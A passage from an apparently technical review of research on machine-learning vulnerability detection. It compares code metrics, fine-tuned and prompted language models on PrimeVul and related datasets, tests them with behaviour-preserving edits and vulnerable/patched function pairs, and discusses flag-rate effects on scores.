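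The team trained a classifier on these numbers for PrimeVul, using software that spent ten minutes searching fifteen traditional kinds of model and combining the best. They fine-tuned five language models on the same data: UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul, with 125 million parameters each, and CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, with about 7 billion each. They repeated each experiment ten times. They also prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to reason step by step about a sample of 2,000 test functions.

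Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags and the share of other functions that it clears. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows results under a strict cap on false alarms, as Ding and colleagues proposed.

| Detector | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Vulnerabilities missed under a strict cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 0.203 | 62.2% | 90.2% |
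| UniXcoder | 0.207 | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| PDBERT | 0.195 | 69.2% | 92.4% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 0.186 | 63.2% | 92.5% |
| LineVul | 0.185 | 68.4% | 92.7% |
| StarCoder 2 | 0.171 | 72.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.053 | 54.2% | 100% |
| Random guessing | 0.044 | 50.2% | 99.6% |

The code metrics tie with the best language model on F1, since the gap is much smaller than UniXcoder's margin of error of 0.014. All five fine-tuned language models beat the code metrics on balanced accuracy, StarCoder 2 by ten points. Some of this disagreement between the two measures probably comes from where each detector sets its threshold. When 97% of functions are not vulnerable, flagging more functions can raise balanced accuracy while the extra false alarms lower F1. But thresholds don't fully explain the tie on F1, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was 0.138 for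 the code metrics and between 0.117 and 0.134 for the language models.

The number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the F1 score that all 23 metrics gave together, and eight metrics each gave more than 75%. Leaving out any one metric made little difference. This is probably because many of the metrics partly measure size, as a long function tends to have more variables, more loops and a bigger syntax tree.

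Bian and colleagues measured how much function length matters in PrimeVul. They sorted the training functions by length into five groups of roughly equal size. The share of vulnerable functions was 0.27% in the shortest group and 9.38% in the longest. They then scored several detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random vulnerable function above a random non-vulnerable one. Ranking functions by length alone gave 0.81, and a classifier based on word frequencies gave 0.85. Four fine-tuned language models, each with at most a few hundred million parameters, gave 0.83 to 0.84.

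Longer functions have more places for a mistake, so a reviewer with only an afternoon might sensibly start with the longest ones. But length doesn't show what is wrong with a function or whether a patch has fixed it.

Bian and colleagues also compared vulnerable functions only with others whose length was within about 5% of theirs. The length rule then fell to 0.50, which is chance. Word frequencies scored 0.65, and the four language models scored 0.67 to 0.71. So the language models did get some information from the content of the code, slightly more than word frequencies did, although the ordinary scores did not show this.

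### Do the language models use the same information?

Two detectors could each find 20 of 100 vulnerable functions with no overlap, so equal scores alone can't show that language models rely on code metrics. Weissberg and colleagues therefore listed four conditions that should hold if the models used information equivalent to the metrics, and tested each one.

A model can use code metrics only if it encodes information about them. To check this, the team used a linear probe, a linear regression trained to predict the metrics from each fine-tuned model's activations just before the final layer. The probe predicted most metrics well. With the number of tree nodes on a logarithmic scale, it explained 91% of the variation for UniXcoder, 86% for PDBERT and 80% for CodeGen 2.5.

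This is the easiest condition to meet. A model that followed a program's behaviour perfectly would probably also represent the program's length. Activations can also hold more than surface counts. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) found that probes on other models separated vulnerable functions from their patched versions better than word frequencies did.

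If a language model and the metrics captured different information, a detector that has both should do better than either alone. The team appended the 23 metrics to each model's activations and retrained the final layers. On average, F1 changed by less than 0.0014, less than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

The other scores cast doubt on this apparent evidence of overlap. Four of the five language models had a lower F1 than the metrics alone. A combined detector that ignored those four models' activations and used the metrics well would have raised the average F1 of the five by about 0.015, ten times the change the team observed. The retrained layers apparently made poor use of the metrics, so they might also have missed complementary information.

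The team then found that the models' predictions rose and fell with the metrics, most strongly with those the regression had recovered best. The exception was that functions with more parameters got lower predictions. But vulnerable functions in PrimeVul are longer on average, so the answers of any detector that beats chance, even a perfect one, will tend to correlate with length.

Correlation can't settle the matter, so the last test looked at what happens when the metrics change. For each function, the team retrieved the commits just before and after the version in PrimeVul and applied those real changes to the code. They recorded the change in the model's prediction, Δ*y*, and the changes in the 23 metrics. They then fitted a linear formula that used only the metric changes to produce an estimate, Δ*s*, of the change in prediction. The quality of the fit is

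R² = 1 − Σ(Δ*y* − Δ*s*)² / Σ(Δ*y* − *m*)²,

where *m* is the average change in prediction and the sums run over all the modified functions. If the metrics account for every change in the model's answers, R² is 1. If the formula does no better than guessing the average change each time, R² is 0.

| Model | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 0.42 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 0.38 |
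| LineVul | 125 million | 0.25 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | near 0 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | near 0 |

Weissberg and colleagues interpret the figures for the three small models as evidence of a causal dependence on the metrics. But a real commit changes more than the metrics. If a developer adds a loop that writes to an array, the counts of loops and variables go up, but the program also has a new operation that could run past the end of the array. A detector that followed the program's behaviour might reasonably rate the code as more likely to be vulnerable. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The team chose real commits because artificial edits might produce code unlike the models' training data. They accept that a hidden variable could have inflated their estimate, and that a linear formula could understate the dependence.

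Bian and colleagues made a cleaner intervention by padding vulnerable functions with text that does not change the program's behaviour. They took 133 functions that a patch had made longer and padded the vulnerable version of each to the patched length. CodeBERT, the model from which LineVul is built, rated the padded copy as more likely to be vulnerable than the original in about 98% of cases when the padding was comments from unrelated functions, and in about 95% when it was declarations of unused variables. Those declarations raise the number of local variables, which was the best single metric in the study by Weissberg and colleagues. The other three small models that Bian and colleagues tested also rated the longer copy higher in most cases when the padding was comments.

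Small fine-tuned classifiers do depend on code size, but only partly. For UniXcoder, the most dependent of the five, the metrics left 58% of the variation in predictions unexplained.

The two larger models are harder to interpret, and the experiment leaves open what they were doing. Weissberg and colleagues suggest that an R² near zero means either that these models analyse code in a more sophisticated way or that they rely on simple features the 23 metrics miss. They prefer the second explanation because better analysis should have produced better scores. That argument is weak on PrimeVul, where missing context can keep even a good analysis from scoring well. StarCoder 2 also had the highest balanced accuracy of all the detectors.

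The low scores also limit the conclusion. A tie at an F1 of 0.2 means that neither detector does the task well, and it can't explain the scores above 0.9 on BigVul. The word-count experiment is the relevant evidence for those scores.

### Prompted models

GPT-4o's F1 of 0.053 is hardly above chance and far below the score from a count of local variables. Unlike GPT-4o, the metrics classifier could learn from PrimeVul's training set that long functions are much more often vulnerable. Weissberg and colleagues also used two rule-based static analysers as detectors, by counting their warnings for each function and applying a cut-off, and got an F1 of up to 0.142. GPT-4o did poorly on isolated functions, but its score is not evidence that it relied on code metrics, and the tests for a common cause covered only the five fine-tuned models.

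Prompted models may even be worse at detecting vulnerabilities in longer functions. *SecVulEval* (2025) compares the vulnerable functions that five such models detected with those they missed. Depending on the model, the median length was 14 to 33 lines for detected functions and 64 to 71 for missed ones. A detector that treated length as a sign of danger would tend to miss the shorter functions instead. A plausible reason is that a long function contains more to keep track of, which would make detection harder for a model that was trying to follow the code.

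GPT-4o is also an old model. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested newer models on 526 functions from PrimeVul. Of the prompted models, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest accuracy, about 71%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, about 0.75. The published precision and recall imply that about half of these functions were vulnerable, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 0.67. These scores can't be compared with the 0.203 for code metrics, which comes from a test set with few vulnerable functions. The 71% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but how much of that margin word counts or code metrics could match would depend on how the 526 functions were chosen.

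*Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought*, a press article from BIFOLD, the team's research institute, therefore makes too broad a claim when it says that metrics achieve 98% of the detection rate of the best modern language models. The 98% is the ratio of two F1 scores, 0.203 for the metrics and 0.207 for UniXcoder, a language model from 2022. In the same article, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, attributes recent progress less to the language models than to the tools and environments they operate in. He may be right, but his team tested no model that could open another file or run the program.

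## Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

An experimenter can change one feature of the code without changing what the program does, then check whether the language model's answer changes. This tests the model's reliance on that feature more directly than a simple baseline does.

Here is the vulnerable `save_name` again:

```c
void save_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
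    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    store_record(buf, len);
}
```

And here it is after three edits:

```c
void save_name(const char *a1, size_t a2) {
    /* copy the name before storing it */
    char a3[64];
    if (0) { a2 = a2 + 1; }
    memcpy(a3, a1, a2);
    store_record(a3, a2);
}
```

The edited version renames the parameters and the buffer, adds a comment, and adds dead code (code that never runs) in the line starting with `if (0)`. The two versions behave identically for every input, so a name longer than 64 bytes still overflows the buffer. In any given program, they are therefore either both vulnerable or both safe.

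Because these edits don't change what a program does, an experimenter can compare a detector's answers before and after an edit without knowing which answer is right. This is useful because so many labels are wrong. According to the review *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), researchers use renaming and dead code most often in such tests.

### Algorithm 1 of Risse and Böhme

Most earlier experimenters edited only the test functions, or edited the training functions in a similar way. Risse and Böhme added a comparison in which the two sets get different edits. Their Algorithm 1 takes a training set, a test set and a list of edits, and works as follows:

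1. Train a detector on the ordinary training set and score it on the ordinary test set. All later scores are compared with this one.
2. Apply one edit to every test function and score the same detector again. The change is the cost of an edit that the detector did not meet in training.
3. Apply the same edit to every training function too, train a new detector, and score it on the edited test set.
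4. Keep the detector from step 3, but score it on test functions that have a different edit.

The algorithm repeats this for every edit and averages the changes. With 11 edits, step 4 covers 110 combinations. If training on edited code teaches a detector to ignore irrelevant changes in general, the detector should do well in both steps 3 and 4. If it has learned to ignore only one particular change, it should do well only in step 3.

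One edit renames the parameters and another renames the function. Others reorder the parameters, move the body into a separate function, or add a call to a new function that returns nothing. Four more insert dead code, white space, a comment, or a commented-out piece of training code. Another removes all comments, and the last applies one of the other ten edits at random.

Risse and Böhme fine-tuned six small language models, including UniXcoder and CodeBERT, on the public release of Devign and on VulDeePecker, a collection of C and C++ snippets of which 28.7% are vulnerable. The averages over the six models were:

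| | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.657 | 0.872 |
| Only the test set edited | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Both sets edited the same way | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| The two sets edited differently | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on the same edit restored 69% of the loss on Devign and 66% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit made the loss 30% larger on Devign and 78% larger on VulDeePecker. These percentages are averages over the models, and the 78% depends heavily on models whose original loss was small. CoTexT's loss, for example, more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa, which had lost the most on VulDeePecker, lost slightly less after training on a different edit.

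Some of the extra loss in step 4 may come from the experiment's design. The training functions all have one edit and the test functions all have another, so the two sets differ in two ways instead of one. In an appendix, Risse and Böhme measure each retrained detector's loss against its own score on unedited functions, and the losses are very similar to those from step 2. Training on one edit therefore seems to leave a detector about as sensitive to the other edits as before. But training on a random mixture of all the edits except one helped somewhat with the omitted edit, perhaps because several edits resemble each other.

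### How much of the score survives

Risse and Böhme conclude that the models "severely overfit" to features unrelated to the label. This phrase fits the contrast between steps 3 and 4 better than it fits the size of the losses. On Devign, a detector that called every function safe would be 54% accurate. The models' average accuracy was about 11 points higher, and the edits removed 2.5 of those points, about a fifth. On VulDeePecker, flagging everything as vulnerable would give an F1 of 0.45, and the edits removed about a tenth of the models' lead over that.

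The averages hide large differences between edits. Renaming, removing comments and adding white space each lowered accuracy on Devign by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model, and adding a call to a new function lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. Several of the edits that caused large drops make the function longer, which fits Bian and colleagues' finding that padding a function raises small models' estimates of its risk.

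The score that remains after the edits could come from reasoning or from surface correlations that the edits leave intact. For example, renaming variables or adding comments changes none of the 23 code metrics from the previous section, so a classifier built on those metrics would give the same answers before and after the edits without understanding the program. The edits explain only a small part of the Devign score, and the experiment doesn't show where the rest comes from.

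A detector that flags every function would show no drop in score after these edits, so Risse and Böhme add a second test, Algorithm 2, which checks whether a detector can tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If an edit makes eight right answers wrong and six wrong answers right among 100 functions, accuracy falls by only two points although 14 answers have changed. *LLMxCPG* (2025) reports a partial case, in which behaviour-preserving edits to PrimeVul functions lowered its detector's precision but increased its recall. The detector found more of the vulnerable functions but also raised more false alarms.

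### Reformatting the code in BigVul

Edits had a much larger effect on BigVul. In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LineVul and a similar small language model, CodeT5+, then applied edits of increasing strength to the test functions. The mildest edit ran the code through a standard formatting tool, which changes only the layout. They tried four styles, including Google's and Mozilla's. A stronger edit also removed the comments and replaced each variable name with twelve random letters. The strongest also renamed functions, inserted unnecessary statements and wrote numbers in unusual notations.

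The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. ReVeal is an older detector that works on a graph of the program, so it has little access to layout. The last column gives LineVul's scores after training on code that the team had split into separate words and symbols, which removes the original spacing and line breaks.

| Test functions | LineVul | CodeT5+ | ReVeal | LineVul, trained without layout |
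|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.1% | 94.6% | 63.6% | 65.2% |
| Reformatted (four styles) | 58–59% | 59% | 63–64% | 65.3% |
| Also renamed, without comments | 50.4% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| Strongest edit | 52.1% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 60.7% |

Reformatting alone removed about four fifths of LineVul's lead over guessing. This is stronger evidence than the low score Steenhoek and colleagues got when they retrained LineVul on code with collapsed whitespace, because here the trained model stayed the same and only the layout of the test functions changed.

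In the last column, LineVul was trained on code without layout and still scored only 65%. This answers most of the objection that reformatted code might be unfamiliar to LineVul and so cause errors even in a detector with a sound method. Imgrund and colleagues point out that some of the shortfall may arise because the model had originally learned from ordinary code. But if LineVul's 93% had come mainly from following the program's behaviour, removing the spaces and line breaks should have lowered its score by far less than 28 points.

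On Devign, by contrast, adding white space lowered the score by less than a point. This edit was different because extra spaces leave most of the existing layout in place. The datasets also differ in that many of BigVul's labels can be predicted from trailing spaces. A detector's sensitivity to an edit therefore depends on its training data, and a result from one dataset may not hold for another.

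Imgrund and colleagues also combine the edits into one figure, which they call "causal accuracy". They give each function *x* the averaged prediction

*p(x)* = Σ *P(a)* · *f(tₐ(x))*,

where *f* is the detector's predicted probability, *tₐ(x)* is the function after edit *a*, and the weights *P(a)* add up to 1. An edit gets more weight if a language model rates the resulting code as more probable, so natural-looking versions count for more. The balanced accuracy of these averaged predictions was 58.7% for LineVul, 59.1% for CodeT5+ and 64.2% for ReVeal.

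The name overstates what the figure measures, however. The average removes only the correlations that the chosen edits disturb, and reformatting, for example, leaves a function's length largely unchanged. The figure can also be too low, because some edits destroy useful evidence. Replacing the parameter name `packet_len` with twelve random letters removes a hint that the value comes from an untrusted source on the network. A function's text rarely shows conclusively whether it is vulnerable, so a careful reader might reasonably think a vulnerability less likely after the renaming, even though the correct label stays the same. Imgrund and colleagues accept that renaming removes some of this information.

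Training on uniformly formatted code made LineVul less dependent on layout. It scored 64% on a separate dataset of flaws from Chromium and Debian, where the original LineVul scored 50%. But it still scored much higher on unedited BigVul functions (84%) than on reformatted ones (about 68%). The researchers suspect that uniform formatting leaves some artifacts in place.

### Sound methods can fail too

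Tools that analyse a program's behaviour can still miss flaws after such edits. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) tests CodeQL, a static analyser that follows data through a program according to written rules. A language model rewrote one function along the path of a known flaw, keeping the flaw, and the researchers counted how often CodeQL stopped reporting it. They traced each miss to a limit in how CodeQL models programs. CodeQL doesn't learn from labelled examples, so it can't have picked up surface correlations from them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) is therefore too quick to interpret losses under such edits as a lack of "true semantic understanding".

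Some edits make code harder for any reader to follow. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 34 billion parameters on PrimeVul and tested some of them on 48,182 edited functions. Splitting a compound condition into separate steps lowered performance by 1.3% on average, while reversing a condition and swapping its two branches lowered it by 15.8%. The researchers suggest that the swap puts unrelated code between statements that belong together. Small models also read only the first 512 tokens of a function, so a swap could push the flaw out of view. Either effect could lower performance even if a model did not rely on surface patterns.

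Replacing all names and strings with neutral labels lowered these models' balanced accuracy by only about 1%, so they mostly did not depend on suggestive names. UniXcoder was the steadiest, losing 0.1% on average across the four structural edits. Li, Qi and colleagues attribute this to its original training, which taught it to treat altered versions of the same code alike. But in Risse and Böhme's experiment, UniXcoder lost more accuracy on Devign than any of the other five models, so its steadiness evidently depends on the edits and the data.

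An edit can also produce code that no programmer would write, and a changed answer then provides little evidence about ordinary use. Risse and Böhme checked for this with a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the one before it. Every edit except parameter renaming left the code at least as predictable as before. The check is weak because a model limited to pairs of adjacent tokens can't detect, for example, that a comment contains an unrelated function.

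### Larger models and agents

Current general-purpose models are not clearly more robust to these edits. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between a model's accuracy on unedited code and its robustness to edits. Agents' results also vary from run to run, so one success on the original program and one failure on the edited version could be due to chance.

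In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran each agent repeatedly on both the original and the edited code. Their 54 tasks involved fixing reported bugs, not finding vulnerabilities. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on two benchmarks and in two agent programs (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), for a total of 16 combinations. Random edits lowered the success rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 combinations. Stronger models sometimes lost more than weaker ones, and the order of the models changed with the agent program.

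*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses for agents that find vulnerabilities. Each agent received a whole program and had to write an input that would crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The instructions allowed it to read the program but not run it. Across nine combinations of model and agent program, the average success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after simple edits such as renaming and adding dead code, and 19.1% after the kind of restructuring that programmers do in routine maintenance.

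| Model and agent program | Original code | Restructured code | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Code | 48% | 22% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 62% |

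The three models that scored highest on the original code lost the largest shares of their success after the edits, though they still found the most flaws. The ranking of models by the share of success they kept is uncertain because the samples were probably small. Most of the success rates on the original code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about ten tasks with three runs each, so GLM-5.3's 10% would be just three successes. The agent program also made a large difference. GPT-6 Sol solved 53% of the original tasks in Codex but only 20% in DeepSeek Harness.

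More reasoning didn't close the gap between original and restructured code. On the original code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20% of the time with reasoning switched off and 63% at the high setting. On the six kinds of restructuring that had lowered its success rate most, its best result was 33%, at the maximum setting. Quadrupling the budget still left it about 20 points below its score on the original code.

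Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could already solve in their original form, which could exaggerate the drop in its performance. But its success rate fell just as sharply on eight randomly chosen tasks, from 67% to 37%. The restructured programs were also nearly equivalent to the originals. The team replayed the crashing input and many others on each program. They also checked 63 edits by hand and found that 58 were fully equivalent and five differed only in how they handled missing values.

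The losses could mean that restructured code is harder to trace, since it can scatter the relevant steps over several functions or files. They could also mean that the models partly remembered the original programs, which are public. A steady score wouldn't have shown whether the models remembered the programs either, and *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) acknowledges this limit for similar edits on a related task.

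The successes on restructured code are more informative than the losses. GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote a working input in more than a third of its attempts, without running the program. A detector that always gives the same answer, or one that counts pointers, could not write such an input, because the input has to make the program reach the flaw. Unless the model remembered a published input, it must have worked out at least part of what the program does.

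## Telling a vulnerable function from its patched version

A fix commit often changes very little of a function, as in the one-line repair of `save_name`. A detector that flags the vulnerable version because it calls `memcpy` or comes from a bug-prone project will therefore almost always flag the repaired version too. The fix does change how the program behaves, so a detector that tracks behaviour could classify the two versions differently.

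Vulnerable-patched pairs test for sensitivity, meaning whether a model's answer changes when the flaw is fixed, rather than the invariance tested by the edits in the previous section. A model that flags every function gets every pair wrong because it also flags the patched version.

### Algorithm 2 and VulnPatchPairs

Risse and Böhme built a dataset of such pairs, VulnPatchPairs, from the public release of Devign. The release identifies each function's commit, so they could fetch the patched version of every vulnerable function from the projects' repositories. The dataset has about 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and half patched.

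Their Algorithm 2 trains one detector on ordinary data and another on pairs, then scores each on both an ordinary test set and a test set of pairs. The accuracies of the six small language models were:

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, pair test | Pair training, pair test | Pair training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
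| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the pairs. Risse and Böhme conclude that models trained on ordinary data can't distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. That fits CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart. The other three scored so far below 50% that they must have responded to some difference between the versions, but they tended to label them the wrong way round. CodeBERT flagged patched functions 41 percentage points more often than vulnerable ones, so reversing all its answers would give 71% accuracy.

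Length may be part of the cause. Most patches add code, and Bian and colleagues found that padding a function raises small models' estimates of its risk. But many patches add only a few lines, which seems too little to produce a 41-point gap. A difference in formatting could also have contributed, since the dataset's vulnerable functions came from Devign and its patched ones came straight from the repositories.

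Wrong labels can't explain scores below 50%. If a function labelled vulnerable is actually harmless, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and be marked right on one of them. If a share *q* of the vulnerable labels is correct, its accuracy would be *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, which is at least 50%. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed 68, so a perfect detector would score 84%. Ding and colleagues applied a stricter rule to VulnPatchPairs and confirmed only 36%, which would lower that score to 68%.

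Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions raised accuracy on new pairs to about 60%, and *PatchCon* (2026) reports that gains from such training can extend to vulnerabilities absent from the training data. But the skill hardly carried over to Devign's ordinary test, where labeling every function safe gives about 54% accuracy.

### PrimeVul's pairs and the four outcomes

Ding and colleagues made pairs a standard part of testing with PrimeVul. They collected 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. A detector sees each version separately, and its two answers produce one of four outcomes:

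- Correct: it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. The share of pairs with this outcome is called pair-correct.
- Both flagged: it calls both versions vulnerable.
- Both cleared: it calls both versions safe.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable version and flags the patched one.

In 2024, they reported these results on the 564 pairs in the test set:

| Detector | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
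|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, fine-tuned | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| CodeGen 2.5, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.8% | 84.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4, two solved examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

The fine-tuned models labeled both versions as not vulnerable in most pairs, as one might expect after training on data in which 97% of functions were not vulnerable. GPT-4 mostly labeled both as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues note that even in its best result, GPT-4 labeled both functions correctly in a smaller share of pairs than random guessing did.

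That comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because random guessing, which got 22.7% of pairs right, also reversed 24.7%. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, the share of pairs it got right was 4.6 percentage points higher than the share it reversed. The difference is small, but slightly larger than the margin of error for 564 pairs.

Pairs can contain shortcuts too. CodeGen 2.5, trained on BigVul, labelled both functions correctly in 41% of that dataset's pairs and swapped the labels in only 3.5%. The same trained model got 1.2% of PrimeVul's pairs right. It had evidently learned to recognise a difference between the vulnerable and patched versions that appears in BigVul but not in PrimeVul, possibly BigVul's known layout artifacts.

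### What a detector would score by flagging at random

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk worked out what scores a detector would get if its answers had nothing to do with the code. Suppose it flags each function with probability *p*. Its two answers on a pair are then independent, so the outcomes have these probabilities:

- Both flagged: *p* × *p* = *p*²
- Both cleared: (1 − *p*)²
- Correct: *p*(1 − *p*)
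- Reversed: (1 − *p*)*p*, the same as correct

Half of the functions it flags are vulnerable, because half of all the functions are, so its precision is ½. It flags a share *p* of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is *p*. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × ½ × *p* / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

With *p* = 0.8, the detector would flag both versions in 64 of 100 pairs and clear both in 4. It would flag only the vulnerable version in 16 pairs and only the patched version in the other 16. Its F1 would be 1.6/2.6, or 0.62, even though it can't tell the versions apart.

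| Flag rate *p* | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 4% | 64% | 16% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

F1 keeps rising as the detector flags more functions. Pair-correct peaks at a flag rate of one half, so it also depends partly on the flag rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk remove this effect by subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs. The difference, which they call the net score, is zero at every flag rate *p* for a detector that flags at random.

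According to the title of their paper, a function-level score measures the flag rate more than the model. This is true of F1 but not of accuracy on paired data. A correct pair contributes two right answers, a reversed pair none, and any other pair one, so accuracy equals ½ plus half the net score. The accuracies from Algorithm 2 therefore already exclude the effect of the flag rate, and CodeBERT's 29.4% corresponds to a net score of −0.41.

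### Seven general-purpose models on six sets of pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models through their makers' or hosts' online interfaces, on pairs from six sources. Five were existing benchmarks, including PrimeVul and VulnPatchPairs, and contributed up to 200 pairs each. For the sixth, they assembled a pool of 5,705 pairs and drew 1,000 from it. Half of those 1,000 came from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program, so their labels do not depend on the commit alone.

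Each model saw one function at a time and had to begin its answer with a verdict, followed by a short justification. The researchers asked three times about each function and took the majority verdict. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, which left ample room for reasoning. These are the results on the 1,000 pairs:

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
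|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.03 | 0.61 |

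Across all 42 combinations of model and source, pair-correct ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared the rankings on these scores using rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions as vulnerable, but only 0.16 with pair-correct, which is within the margin of error of zero.

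GPT-5.2 is the clearest example. It had or tied for the highest F1 on five of the six sources, but its pair-correct score on those five was only 0.08 to 0.12. Its F1 on the 1,000 pairs was 0.67, the same as a program would get by flagging every function, and GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of them.

Claude Opus 4.8 also did better than random by net score, although its pair-correct was below random. It flagged 63% of the functions. A random detector with that flag rate would get 23% of the pairs right and reverse another 23%, while Opus got 17.7% right and reversed 1.9%. When Opus gave different answers for the two versions, it was right nine times out of ten. Qwen3 8B, a far smaller model with a higher pair-correct, was right about two times out of three.

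Several of these models did respond to patches, but rarely. The models gave both versions the same answer for most pairs, and did so more often than their flag rates alone would produce. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. This fits most of the verdicts, but "determines" is too strong for a model like Grok 4.3, which gave different answers on 29% of pairs and, in most of those, flagged only the vulnerable version.

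They also ran 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on the 1,000 pairs. Of all 68 models and versions compared, 37 had net scores indistinguishable from zero. The best open models, versions of Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3. Seven models tuned for security work all scored between −0.03 and 0.04, so training on security material had not taught them to recognise patches.

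The way the researchers read the verdicts does not explain the low scores. They had three other language models read every full analysis and decide what it concluded, which changed pair-correct by a median of 0.001. The change was much larger for a few models. One of the three judge models lowered GPT-5.2's pair-correct from 0.11 to 0.06, mostly because it read analyses with a "not vulnerable" verdict as describing a vulnerability.

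### What a probe finds in the activations

A model might encode information about a patch without using it in its verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for such information in 67 open models. They averaged each model's internal activations over all the tokens in a function, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these averages to separate vulnerable from patched versions. They always tested the probe on projects that were not in its training data.

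The probe succeeded on a pair if it gave the vulnerable version a higher score than its patch. This is easier than giving a verdict on each function, because the probe doesn't need a threshold that works for all functions. In a closer comparison on six of the models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own verdicts, scored the same way with ties counting as half, got 50% to 57%.

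Function length could explain why the models seem to hold much more information than they use. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter version as vulnerable would have beaten every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, and at 125 pairs in which the patch had made the function shorter.

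| Method | All 1,000 pairs | Similar length | Patch removed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (range, then medians) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Word frequencies | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
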